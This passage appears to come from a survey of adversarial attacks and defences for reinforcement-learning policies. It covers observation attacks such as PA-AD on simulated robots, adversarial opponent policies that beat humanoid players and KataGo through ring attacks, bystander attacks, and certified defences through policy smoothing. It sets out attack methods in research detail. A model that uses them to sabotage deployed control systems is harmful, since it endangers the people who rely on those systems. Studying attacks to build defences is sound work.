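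The attacker's output is as long as the observation, which makes learning slow when there are many inputs. Ant has 111 inputs but only eight motors. PA-AD, the attack that Sun and colleagues propose, uses this difference by splitting the work between two parts:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and outputs the action that it wants the victim to take.
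2. The actor, an optimisation procedure that does no learning, searches the budget for the observation that brings the victim's action as close as possible to that target.
3. The victim acts on this observation, and the director learns from the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

In the two-state example, the director would have to learn that y leads to T, and the actor would find the false reading that produces y. For victims that choose actions at random from learned probabilities, the director picks a direction in which to push those probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together find a best attack, because at least one best attack always lies at the outer edge of what the attacker can reach. The actor requires access to the victim's network, so PA-AD as Sun and colleagues run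 it is a white-box attack.

The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for policies with no defence. The maximal-difference attack pushes the action as far as possible from the original one. The robust Sarsa attack learns its own estimate of action values, then induces an action with a low estimated value.

| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
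|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Random noise reduced Ant's return by less than 8%. The robust Sarsa attack nearly stopped it, leaving a small positive return, and the learned adversary made it run the wrong way. PA-AD harmed Ant even more, which fits the idea that directing eight motors is easier to learn than falsifying 111 inputs. In the Atari game Pong, Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and the directly learned adversary for the same number of steps, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. The DQN policy still scored 20 out of 21 against the directly learned adversary, but −21 against PA-AD.

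Neither attack is consistently stronger on the robots. The learned adversary did more harm to HalfCheetah, and later results were also mixed. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained new policies for the same four robots and attacked them with the same budgets. PA-AD was the most harmful attack on Walker2d and Ant, but the learned adversary again did more harm to HalfCheetah, and it reduced Hopper's return to 79, compared with 823 under PA-AD. Even an attack that is optimal in theory depends on how well it is trained, so a careful test runs both and reports the lower return.

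### How one small disturbance grows

Walking robots can magnify small errors even when nobody attacks them. Start two copies of a robot in almost the same position and let the same policy control both. If the gap between them changes on average like

gap after t steps ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

then λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. When λ is negative, the copies converge and the policy corrects the error. When it is positive, they drift apart exponentially until the gap is as large as the robot's range of motion permits. Physicists call this bounded but unpredictable behaviour chaos.

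Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated bodies. They tested policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. All three produced positive exponents on the four walking and running tasks. With no control at all, the exponent was zero, so the sensitivity arises only when a policy acts on the body. On the simplest tasks, such as moving a point to a target or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, while Dreamer V3's policies were still mildly chaotic.

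In one demonstration, changing the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees caused the runs to separate after about 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and the total rewards differed considerably. The measured exponents are consistent with this result. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was 0.161, so a gap doubles roughly every four steps and would grow from 0.0001 to 1 in about 57 steps.

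These experiments changed the robot's true state and left its observations accurate. But a false observation that slightly changes one action also changes the next true state, and the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs can then grow in the same way without further interference. Young and Pugeault argue that attackers could exploit this sensitivity to steer a robot towards its worst outcomes, but they did not build such an attack. A large gap is not necessarily harmful, since two copies of a walker can be out of step and both walk well. To check whether the rewards were also sensitive, Young and Pugeault computed an exponent for them, which was positive on the four harder tasks.

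Their remedy adds a penalty during training. Dreamer V3's model predicts several possible futures from the same state, and the penalty grows with the variance among them, so the policy learns to prefer behaviour with predictable outcomes. The exponent on the walking task fell from 0.161 to 0.141, so the growth from 0.0001 to 1 takes only about nine steps longer.

Under random Gaussian noise, performance improved on four of the six tasks compared, but the improvements did not correspond closely to drops in the exponent. Among the walking and running tasks, the standing task had the largest drop, from 0.169 to 0.065, yet its performance under noise barely improved. Performance on the pole swing-up task improved even though its exponent rose slightly. The penalty may therefore help for some reason other than reduced chaos. Since random noise barely hurt Ant in the earlier table, good performance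 under noise is also weak evidence of resistance to a planned attack.

### Training a policy to withstand the attacker

Zhang and colleagues' defence follows directly from their bound. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

penalty = κ × Σₛ max over s̃ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

For each state in the training batch, the program looks for the false observation that shifts the policy's action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that shift. It can search by gradient steps or use a convex relaxation, a calculation that bounds every output the network could give for observations within the budget. The weight κ sets how much smoothness matters compared with reward. The penalty is the same for a shift that would make the robot fall as for an equally large one that wouldn't affect its return.

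Too much smoothness lowers a policy's return even without an attack. On Hopper, the largest weight tested, κ = 1, reduced it to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the usual smoothness-trained policy. No weight made the policy as robust to the strongest attack as the best alternating method did.

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) switches between training the attacker and training the policy, each on a new batch of episodes while the other is frozen. The policy has to learn from the false observations it received, since using the true states in these updates made the results worse. Because memory can help against a fixed attacker, the experiments also included policies with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from earlier steps.

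The next table gives each policy's lowest average return under any of six kinds of attack. Testing each policy involved hundreds of separately tuned attackers. Results vary a good deal between training runs, so for every entry the researchers trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
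| Training against an older attack based on Q-values | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| Memory alone | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Alternating training | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Alternating training and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| Alternating training, memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Training against a weak attacker left the Hopper and Walker2d policies performing worse than with no defence. Adding memory alone made little difference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* states in its text that alternating training without memory beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its figures show the opposite. The strong results come from combining alternating training, memory and the smoothness penalty, and on Ant most of the gain comes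 from adding the penalty.

A different kind of defence estimates the worst case without training an attacker. For each next state, it works out the set A(s′) of actions that a false observation within the budget could induce, and it trains a second value function on the rule

Q_worst(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

The policy then learns to score well on both the ordinary value and the worst-case value. Suppose an agent can go either to state S from the earlier example or to a safe state that yields 8 whatever the agent or attacker does. S has the higher ordinary value, 10 against 8, but its worst-case value is −14, while the safe state's is still 8. An agent that gives enough weight to worst-case values therefore avoids S. Smoothing the policy at S would not protect the agent if the false reading still succeeded there.

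For a neural policy, A(s′) has to be approximated, and if the approximate set is too large, the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be. A tree has an advantage because its A(s′) is exactly the set of actions in the boxes that the attacker can reach within its budget.

### Which defences hold

Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD with the same budgets and got much lower returns than those in the last table. Ant's return fell from 2,511 to −1,296 with smoothness training, and from 3,765 to 220 with the combined defence. Returns with the combined defence were also far lower on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

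They then repeated alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker and called this method PA-ATLA. The table shows each policy's return without an attack and its lowest return under five attacks: random noise, maximal difference, robust Sarsa, the learned adversary and PA-AD.

| Robot | Smoothness penalty: no attack / lowest | ATLA with memory and smoothness: no attack / lowest | PA-ATLA: no attack / lowest |
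|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-ATLA has the highest return under attack on all four robots and keeps between 44% and 61% of its unattacked return. None of these defences leaves the robot's performance roughly intact. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty keeps about 69% of its policy's unattacked return, but that return is barely half that of an ordinary policy.

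PA-ATLA's lead also needs qualifying, because it trained against PA-AD, the attack that does the most damage to its rivals, and so is best prepared for that attack. Its lowest return on Hopper was 1,529, under the older learned adversary, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues rank the defences by their average return across the attacks, which hides such a gap, but an attacker will use whichever method works best. PA-ATLA's returns could also fall under a stronger attack, as those of the earlier defences did.

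### The price in ordinary return

Robust training often lowers the return when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues argue that robustness and high return without an attack are compatible in most practical tasks, although one reading of Zhang and colleagues' theorem is that they inherently conflict. Li and colleagues' version of the decision process restricts the attacker to false observations that would not change the best action. Under this condition, a policy that is optimal without an attacker can also be optimal against the strongest one.

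The two-room example violates the condition because the best action in L differs from the best action in R. Whether robots satisfy it is less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. With continuous motor commands, a slightly different joint angle usually requires a slightly different force, so the condition can hold only approximately. The difference in force may still be too small to matter.

Li and colleagues attribute the conflict seen in practice between high return and robustness to how policies are trained, rather than to the goals themselves. Both ordinary and adversarial training adjust the network's parameters in whatever direction currently improves the return, and they stop where no small adjustment helps, which may be far from the best policy. Ordinary training tends to stop at policies with high returns that are easy to disrupt. Training against the strongest attacker changes which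 adjustments improve the return and creates many more stopping points, often at robust policies with low returns. Li and colleagues construct an example with only two states and two actions in which adversarial training stops at a robust policy whose gain over the worst possible policy is less than half that of ordinary training.

Their robot experiments show the same pattern. The lowest return here is over six attacks, including the learned adversary and PA-AD.

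| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack / lowest | Adversarial training: no attack / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

The worst attack lowers the adversarially trained Ant's return by less than 4%, but even without an attack, that return is less than a third of the ordinary policy's. One result outside the table supports the explanation that training stopped too early. False readings from an attack based on Q-values raised the adversarially trained Hopper's return by half, from 2,101 to 3,156, so a much better policy existed than the one training had found.

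Li and colleagues propose BARPO, a method that adjusts the attacker's strength during training to keep the policy from getting stuck early, and mixes in ordinary training steps. They report that it consistently does better than plain adversarial training, with or without an attack.

The older results already suggest that the loss in unattacked return is not fixed. PA-ATLA's Ant earned 5,469 without an attack, about as much as an undefended policy, and never fell below 2,986 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The two groups trained and tuned their attackers separately, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but tuning of the attacks can't easily explain a difference of more than 3,700 in unattacked return. Much of the loss that Li and colleagues measured seems to come from the plain form of adversarial training.

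## Wrestling robots and Go: attacks by another player

All the attackers so far could alter the victim's input. Most people who share a road or a market with a learned policy can't edit its camera images or change other people's orders in its data feed, but they can affect what it observes by choosing where to walk or which orders to send. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such ordinary actions are enough to defeat a policy.

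### Contests between simulated robots

"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" used four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator, for which other researchers had already trained and released strong players. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants are wrestling matches between humanoids and four-legged robots respectively, in which a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen. Each player observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

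The released players had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. One might expect this to make them robust, because all their training was against opponents trying to beat them.

Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it. The frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, as it was for the learned observation attackers in the previous section, but here the attacker acts by applying forces to its own joints. They trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

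In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground. In Sumo Humans, where the first player to fall loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. But against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best released opponent did.

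These poses are unlike anything in the victims' training, but unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses. An opponent that moved at random, or that exerted no force and collapsed, won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games. In Kick and Defend, such opponents won as much as 30% to 50% of the time, so some of the goalkeeper's success there required no skill.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

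A blocker that lies on the floor might still win physically, for instance by being in the way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues changed only the runner's readings of its opponent's joints, replacing them with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Observes a fixed starting position instead | 78% | at most 1% |

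The blindfold made the runner play worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but restored its play almost completely against the adversarial blocker. The bodies, the physics and the attacker's policy were the same with and without the blindfold, so the attack must have worked through the runner's observations of its opponent. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear.

This differs from an observation attack because the runner's sensors correctly recorded how the blocker was lying. The attacker used legal moves to change the true state, and picked states in which the victim would act badly. A perturbation budget therefore does not limit the attack. A policy could have a large action radius in every state it normally visits and still fail, since the opponent can move its joints much further than any small ε.

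The masking result also matters for simple policies. A small tree that never tests the opponent's joints would be immune to this attack, and anyone could confirm that by reading it. But the masked runner was also immune, and it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time, so ignoring a competent opponent makes a policy much weaker. Pong agents that rely on the position of the opponent's paddle pose a similar problem.

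Gleave and colleagues suspected that the number of inputs the attacker controls also matters. The attacker sets 24 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where it won far less often. This is weak evidence at best, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one.

Gleave and colleagues then tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversarial blocker. This cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then played badly against the normal one. Training against both blockers largely prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before the extra training. New blockers trained against either improved runner won at least as often as the first adversarial blocker had, now by lying flat and tripping the runner. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging,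 because the attacker had to interfere physically and could no longer win by its pose alone.

### A ring of stones that defeats KataGo

The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so limited skill might have explained their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it.

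KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then explores continuations, guided by the network. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before a move. Even without search, the network plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than any human.

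The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started from random weights and trained on games against a frozen KataGo, using KataGo's network in its own tree search to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search would have assumed that the opponent chooses moves as the attacker does, so it would not have targeted KataGo's specific weaknesses. Because the attacker would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones with more search.

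The first attack it found was almost a technicality. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended in a position that the attacker had won under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and the attacker's training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with one hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. With the rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

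Training a new attacker against the version with this rule produced the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not. The results in the table are against KataGo without the passing rule, so the attack does not depend on that rule.

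| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Training this attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, much more than the passing attack needed.

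The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. For most of a game it loses, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in ring positions with its activity in nearly identical positions where a single stone breaks the ring. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26 and much less in earlier layers. This narrows down where the error arises, but it does not provide a rule that somebody could read and correct.

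Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games. People had much more success with the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

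An attacker can find a flaw in a policy without being able to read the policy itself. KataGo's network is about as unreadable as a policy can be, yet people learned its weakness from game records and used it against programs whose weights they had never seen. This weakens the argument that readable policies are easier to attack because attackers can read them too.

### Three defences for Go programs

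In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) could not measure robustness against a perturbation budget, because Go has none. They instead asked whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to learn to beat it, and whether extra search during the game removes the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was under way. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved victim.

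The third defence replaced the convolutional networks used by KataGo and its rivals, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which then fails on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits per move, the program reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

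For each defence they then trained new attackers. The table shows how often these won.

| Victim | New attacker | KataGo-style visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from the two attacks above | Attack with a larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
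| Victim after nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo's later networks hardly ever lost to the original ring attacker, and after nine rounds the victim usually beat every earlier attacker in the series. But newly trained attackers still beat the defended networks, often with little computation. The gift attack used 6% as much computation as training the victim, and the separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5%. The latter reached a win rate above 60% against a victim with 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

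Extra search greatly weakens the attack in some rows. The separate attacker almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. The defences have made attacks harder when the defender can run that much search, but the program still falls short of human standards, since the variations that defeat it look trivial to a human player.

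KataGo's developer explained the pattern in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings rarely occur in self-play, and there are a huge number of kinds. The ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be alive or dead, and either can be in a race with surrounding groups. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play covers them fairly well, and what the network learns from them does not seem to carry over to rings. An attacker needs only one kind that the victim handles badly and stops searching once it finds one, and training the victim on that kind does not improve its play against the others.

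The gift attack has a different cause. KataGo gives up two stones in a particular shape and then cannot recapture, because a rule against repeating board positions forbids it. That rule almost never matters, and the developer found that KataGo's evaluation of these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily.

The vision transformer's 78% loss rate suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Even without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. All these programs trained through self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely cause, although their experiments did not isolate it. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, but in their own arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation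 as defending against them.

### Training against a source of disturbing forces

Training a policy alongside an adversary predates both sets of attacks. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots trained in a simulator to work in the real world, where friction and weight never quite match the model. They treated these errors as extra forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion at the point of contact. So they trained a second policy to apply the most damaging forces it could, within a limit, at chosen points such as the robot's feet.

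As in the alternating training of the previous section, the robot's policy and the adversary take turns to improve. The ideal result is a policy that solves

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

where μ is the robot's policy, ν the adversary's, and R the robot's expected return. The forces alter the dynamics and leave the observations accurate.

The adversary learned some sensible tricks. For example, when a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

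Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with this method and 50 without. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversarially trained policies had the higher average return even when nothing disturbed them. The best policies from each group differed less. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 on Walker2d and 3,590 on Hopper, compared with 5,418 and 3,614 for the best policy trained without the method. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when weight and friction changed, and when new adversaries were trained to attack the finished policies. But these adversaries resembled the ones used in training, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would handle a different kind of attack.

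A small example shows how training against one opponent at a time can fail. Suppose a robot can lean left, lean right or take a wide stance, and an adversary pushes it from one side. The robot earns these returns:

| Robot | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 10 | 0 |
| Leans right | 0 | 10 |
| Wide stance | 6 | 6 |

The robot trains against pushes from the left, learns to lean left, and earns 10. A new adversary then pushes from the right, and the robot earns nothing. More training makes it lean right, so the next adversary pushes from the left again. This process never reaches the wide stance, which has the best worst case, because that stance is never the best response to pushes from one side. If the robot instead trains on both pushes equally often, it learns the wide stance, which earns 6, while leaning earns 5 on average.

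Pinto and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and warned that a policy could overfit to a fixed adversary, so their adversary keeps learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) goes further and trains against a group of adversaries. It reports that policies trained against one adversary handled random noise on their actions fairly well, but that training against the group gave better protection against a newly trained attacker. The method updates only the few adversaries that currently do the most harm. A variant that updated all of them performed badly even against the most harmful member of its own group. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can also learn faster than the robot's policy, which leads to excessive forces and unstable training.

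The Go victims failed for a somewhat different reason. They kept beating the old attackers, because their training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, but nine attackers are a tiny sample of the possible ring attacks.

### Attackers with better rewards, and bystanders

Recent work has concentrated on what the attacker should aim for, because a reward given only at the end of a match provides little guidance on how to win. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) have one language model write several candidate reward functions and briefly train an attacker with each. A second model uses the training results to pick the best function, and the first then writes improved versions. For sumo, the rewards include a penalty when the attacker tilts and a bonus for unbalancing the opponent. The method also identifies states in which a random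 action would harm the victim most, and gives the attacker an extra reward for exploiting them. Jiang and colleagues report much higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies achieved, although their attacker also sees the victim's observations.

An attacker can also be a bystander that takes no part in the victim's task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such bystanders, such as neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a simulated road. The victim's reward is unknown to the attacker, so the method can't simply reverse it and instead rewards the bystanders for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task. Because the bystanders observe only part of the scene, a network with memory estimates their reward at each step and learns from the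 outcome of the whole episode.

| Task | Victim's success rate, no attack | With hostile bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

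The paper states that the attack cuts success from at least 95% to at most 10% everywhere, but its own driving results contradict this. The intersection policy was also unreliable before the attack. More importantly, none of the paper's five research questions addresses whether the attack confuses the policy or physically obstructs it. Both driving scenarios contain three hostile cars, which can make a road impassable for any driver, however robust. A masking test like that of Gleave and colleagues would help distinguish the two.

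Retraining the victim against the bystanders again made it perform worse when it wasn't under attack. On one StarCraft II map, its success rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its success rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. With CAMP, a defence designed for corrupted observations, the single marine succeeded 6% of the time under attack. With PATROL, which treats training as a game between attacker and defender, it succeeded 82% of the time, but this fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

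All the victims in these experiments are neural policies. Peng and colleagues leave attacks on rule-based systems to future work. They expect difficulties because such systems may have no value function for the attack to estimate, and many do not act in real time alongside the attacker. Neither difficulty seems serious for a tree or a short program that drives the same car in the same simulator. The attack of Gleave and colleagues needs only the victim's actions, so it would apply unchanged, as would the learned observation attack. However, the owner of a small tree can see exactly which of its tests depend on other cars, and so where a hostile driver could influence it.

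## Guarantees for neural policies: adding noise to observations

Most of the defences so far worked only until somebody trained a better attacker. A proof could end that cycle, at least for attackers who stay within a stated budget. Researchers have tried to prove two things about policies under observation attacks. The first is that an attack cannot change the action in a given state, which sets a lower bound on the action radius. The second is that an attack cannot reduce the return over a whole episode below some figure, called the certified return.

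### Why one weak state spoils the proof

A proof that the action cannot change also protects the return, but only if it covers every state the agent visits. Suppose that in an episode of 1,000 steps the radius is 0.05 at 999 steps and 0.005 at one. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can change the action at that one step. The agent may then enter a series of states that the radii from the original episode don't cover. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that a guarantee on the return then becomes either empty or impractical to compute.

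In Pong, a proof that needs every action to stay unchanged will fail at steps that could not have lost the agent a point. Wu and colleagues computed a lower bound on the action radius at each step and found that it is smallest when the action matters least. The bound is low while the ball flies towards the opponent, rises once the opponent has hit it back, and is highest as the ball nears the agent's own paddle. It collapses when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen.

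This kind of proof does not apply to continuous actions, such as motor forces, because almost any false reading changes the action slightly.

### Noise as a defence

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The share of copies that receive a given label therefore cannot change much, whatever the classifier does inside. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, gives the radius within which the answer is safe:

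r = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common labels, each adjusted for sampling error. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 1.28σ.

Noise can also protect a policy, even a readable one. Policy B in the four-cell world, with its threshold at x = 0.51, gets a return of 0 against an attacker who reports 0.52 instead of 0.5. If the agent adds its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to x before applying the rule, the false reading averages 0.52 but falls below the threshold about 31% of the time, and the agent then moves right. Because the attack must work at every step to hold the agent back, the noise raises the return against the worst attacker with ε = 0.02 from 0 to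 96.5. Without an attack, the noise lowers the return only from 98.0 to 97.9.

### An attacker who adapts to the noise

Kumar and colleagues call this defence policy smoothing. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result, at almost no extra cost. Their attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B

where ‖δₜ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation at step t. The attacker may spend it all at one critical moment or spread it out. A budget of ε at each of H steps adds up to ε√H, so a seemingly harmless 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps makes a total of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

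The classifier proof does not carry over to an episode treated as a single long input, because it requires the attacker's shift to be fixed before the noise is drawn. In an episode, the attacker can learn something about the first noise value from the agent's first action and use it to choose the second perturbation. If it does, the distribution of attacked observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

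A two-step game shows the advantage of an attacker who can react to the agent's moves. The true reading is 0 at both steps, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At the first step the agent goes left if the noisy reading is negative and right if it is positive, and either move is safe. At the second step an agent on the left fails if the noisy reading is above 2.05, and an agent on the right fails if it is below −2.05. Without an attack, the agent succeeds 98% of the time. If an attacker with B = 1 decides in advance to push the second reading up, the push helps the agent as often as it hurts, and the success rate falls to 93%. The best plan fixed in advance lowers it to about 92%. An attacker who sees which way the agent went, and then pushes the second reading in the harmful direction, lowers it to 85%.

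Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by showing that, in the worst case over all games and policies, adapting gains the attacker nothing beyond a simple attack that does not adapt. The argument works backwards through the episode:

1. An attacker who acts at random is no stronger than one who doesn't, because at least one of the possible random choices does as much harm as the average.
2. Once everything before the last perturbation has happened, that perturbation is a fixed shift. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the shift matters.
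3. The attacker can therefore move the last perturbation's share of the budget to the step before without weakening the worst case. The lengths combine like the sides of a right triangle, so 3 and 4 make 5.
4. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one number of the first observation. At that point the attacker has seen no noise to adapt to, and the classifier proof applies.

If the smoothed policy achieves some result, such as a return above 100, with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget

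probability of the same result ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

For p = 0.98, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.05. With B/σ = 1, the guaranteed probability is Φ(1.05), or about 0.85, which is exactly what the adapting attacker left in the two-step game. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows relative to the noise:

| B/σ | Guaranteed probability if p = 0.98 | Guaranteed probability if p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
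| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

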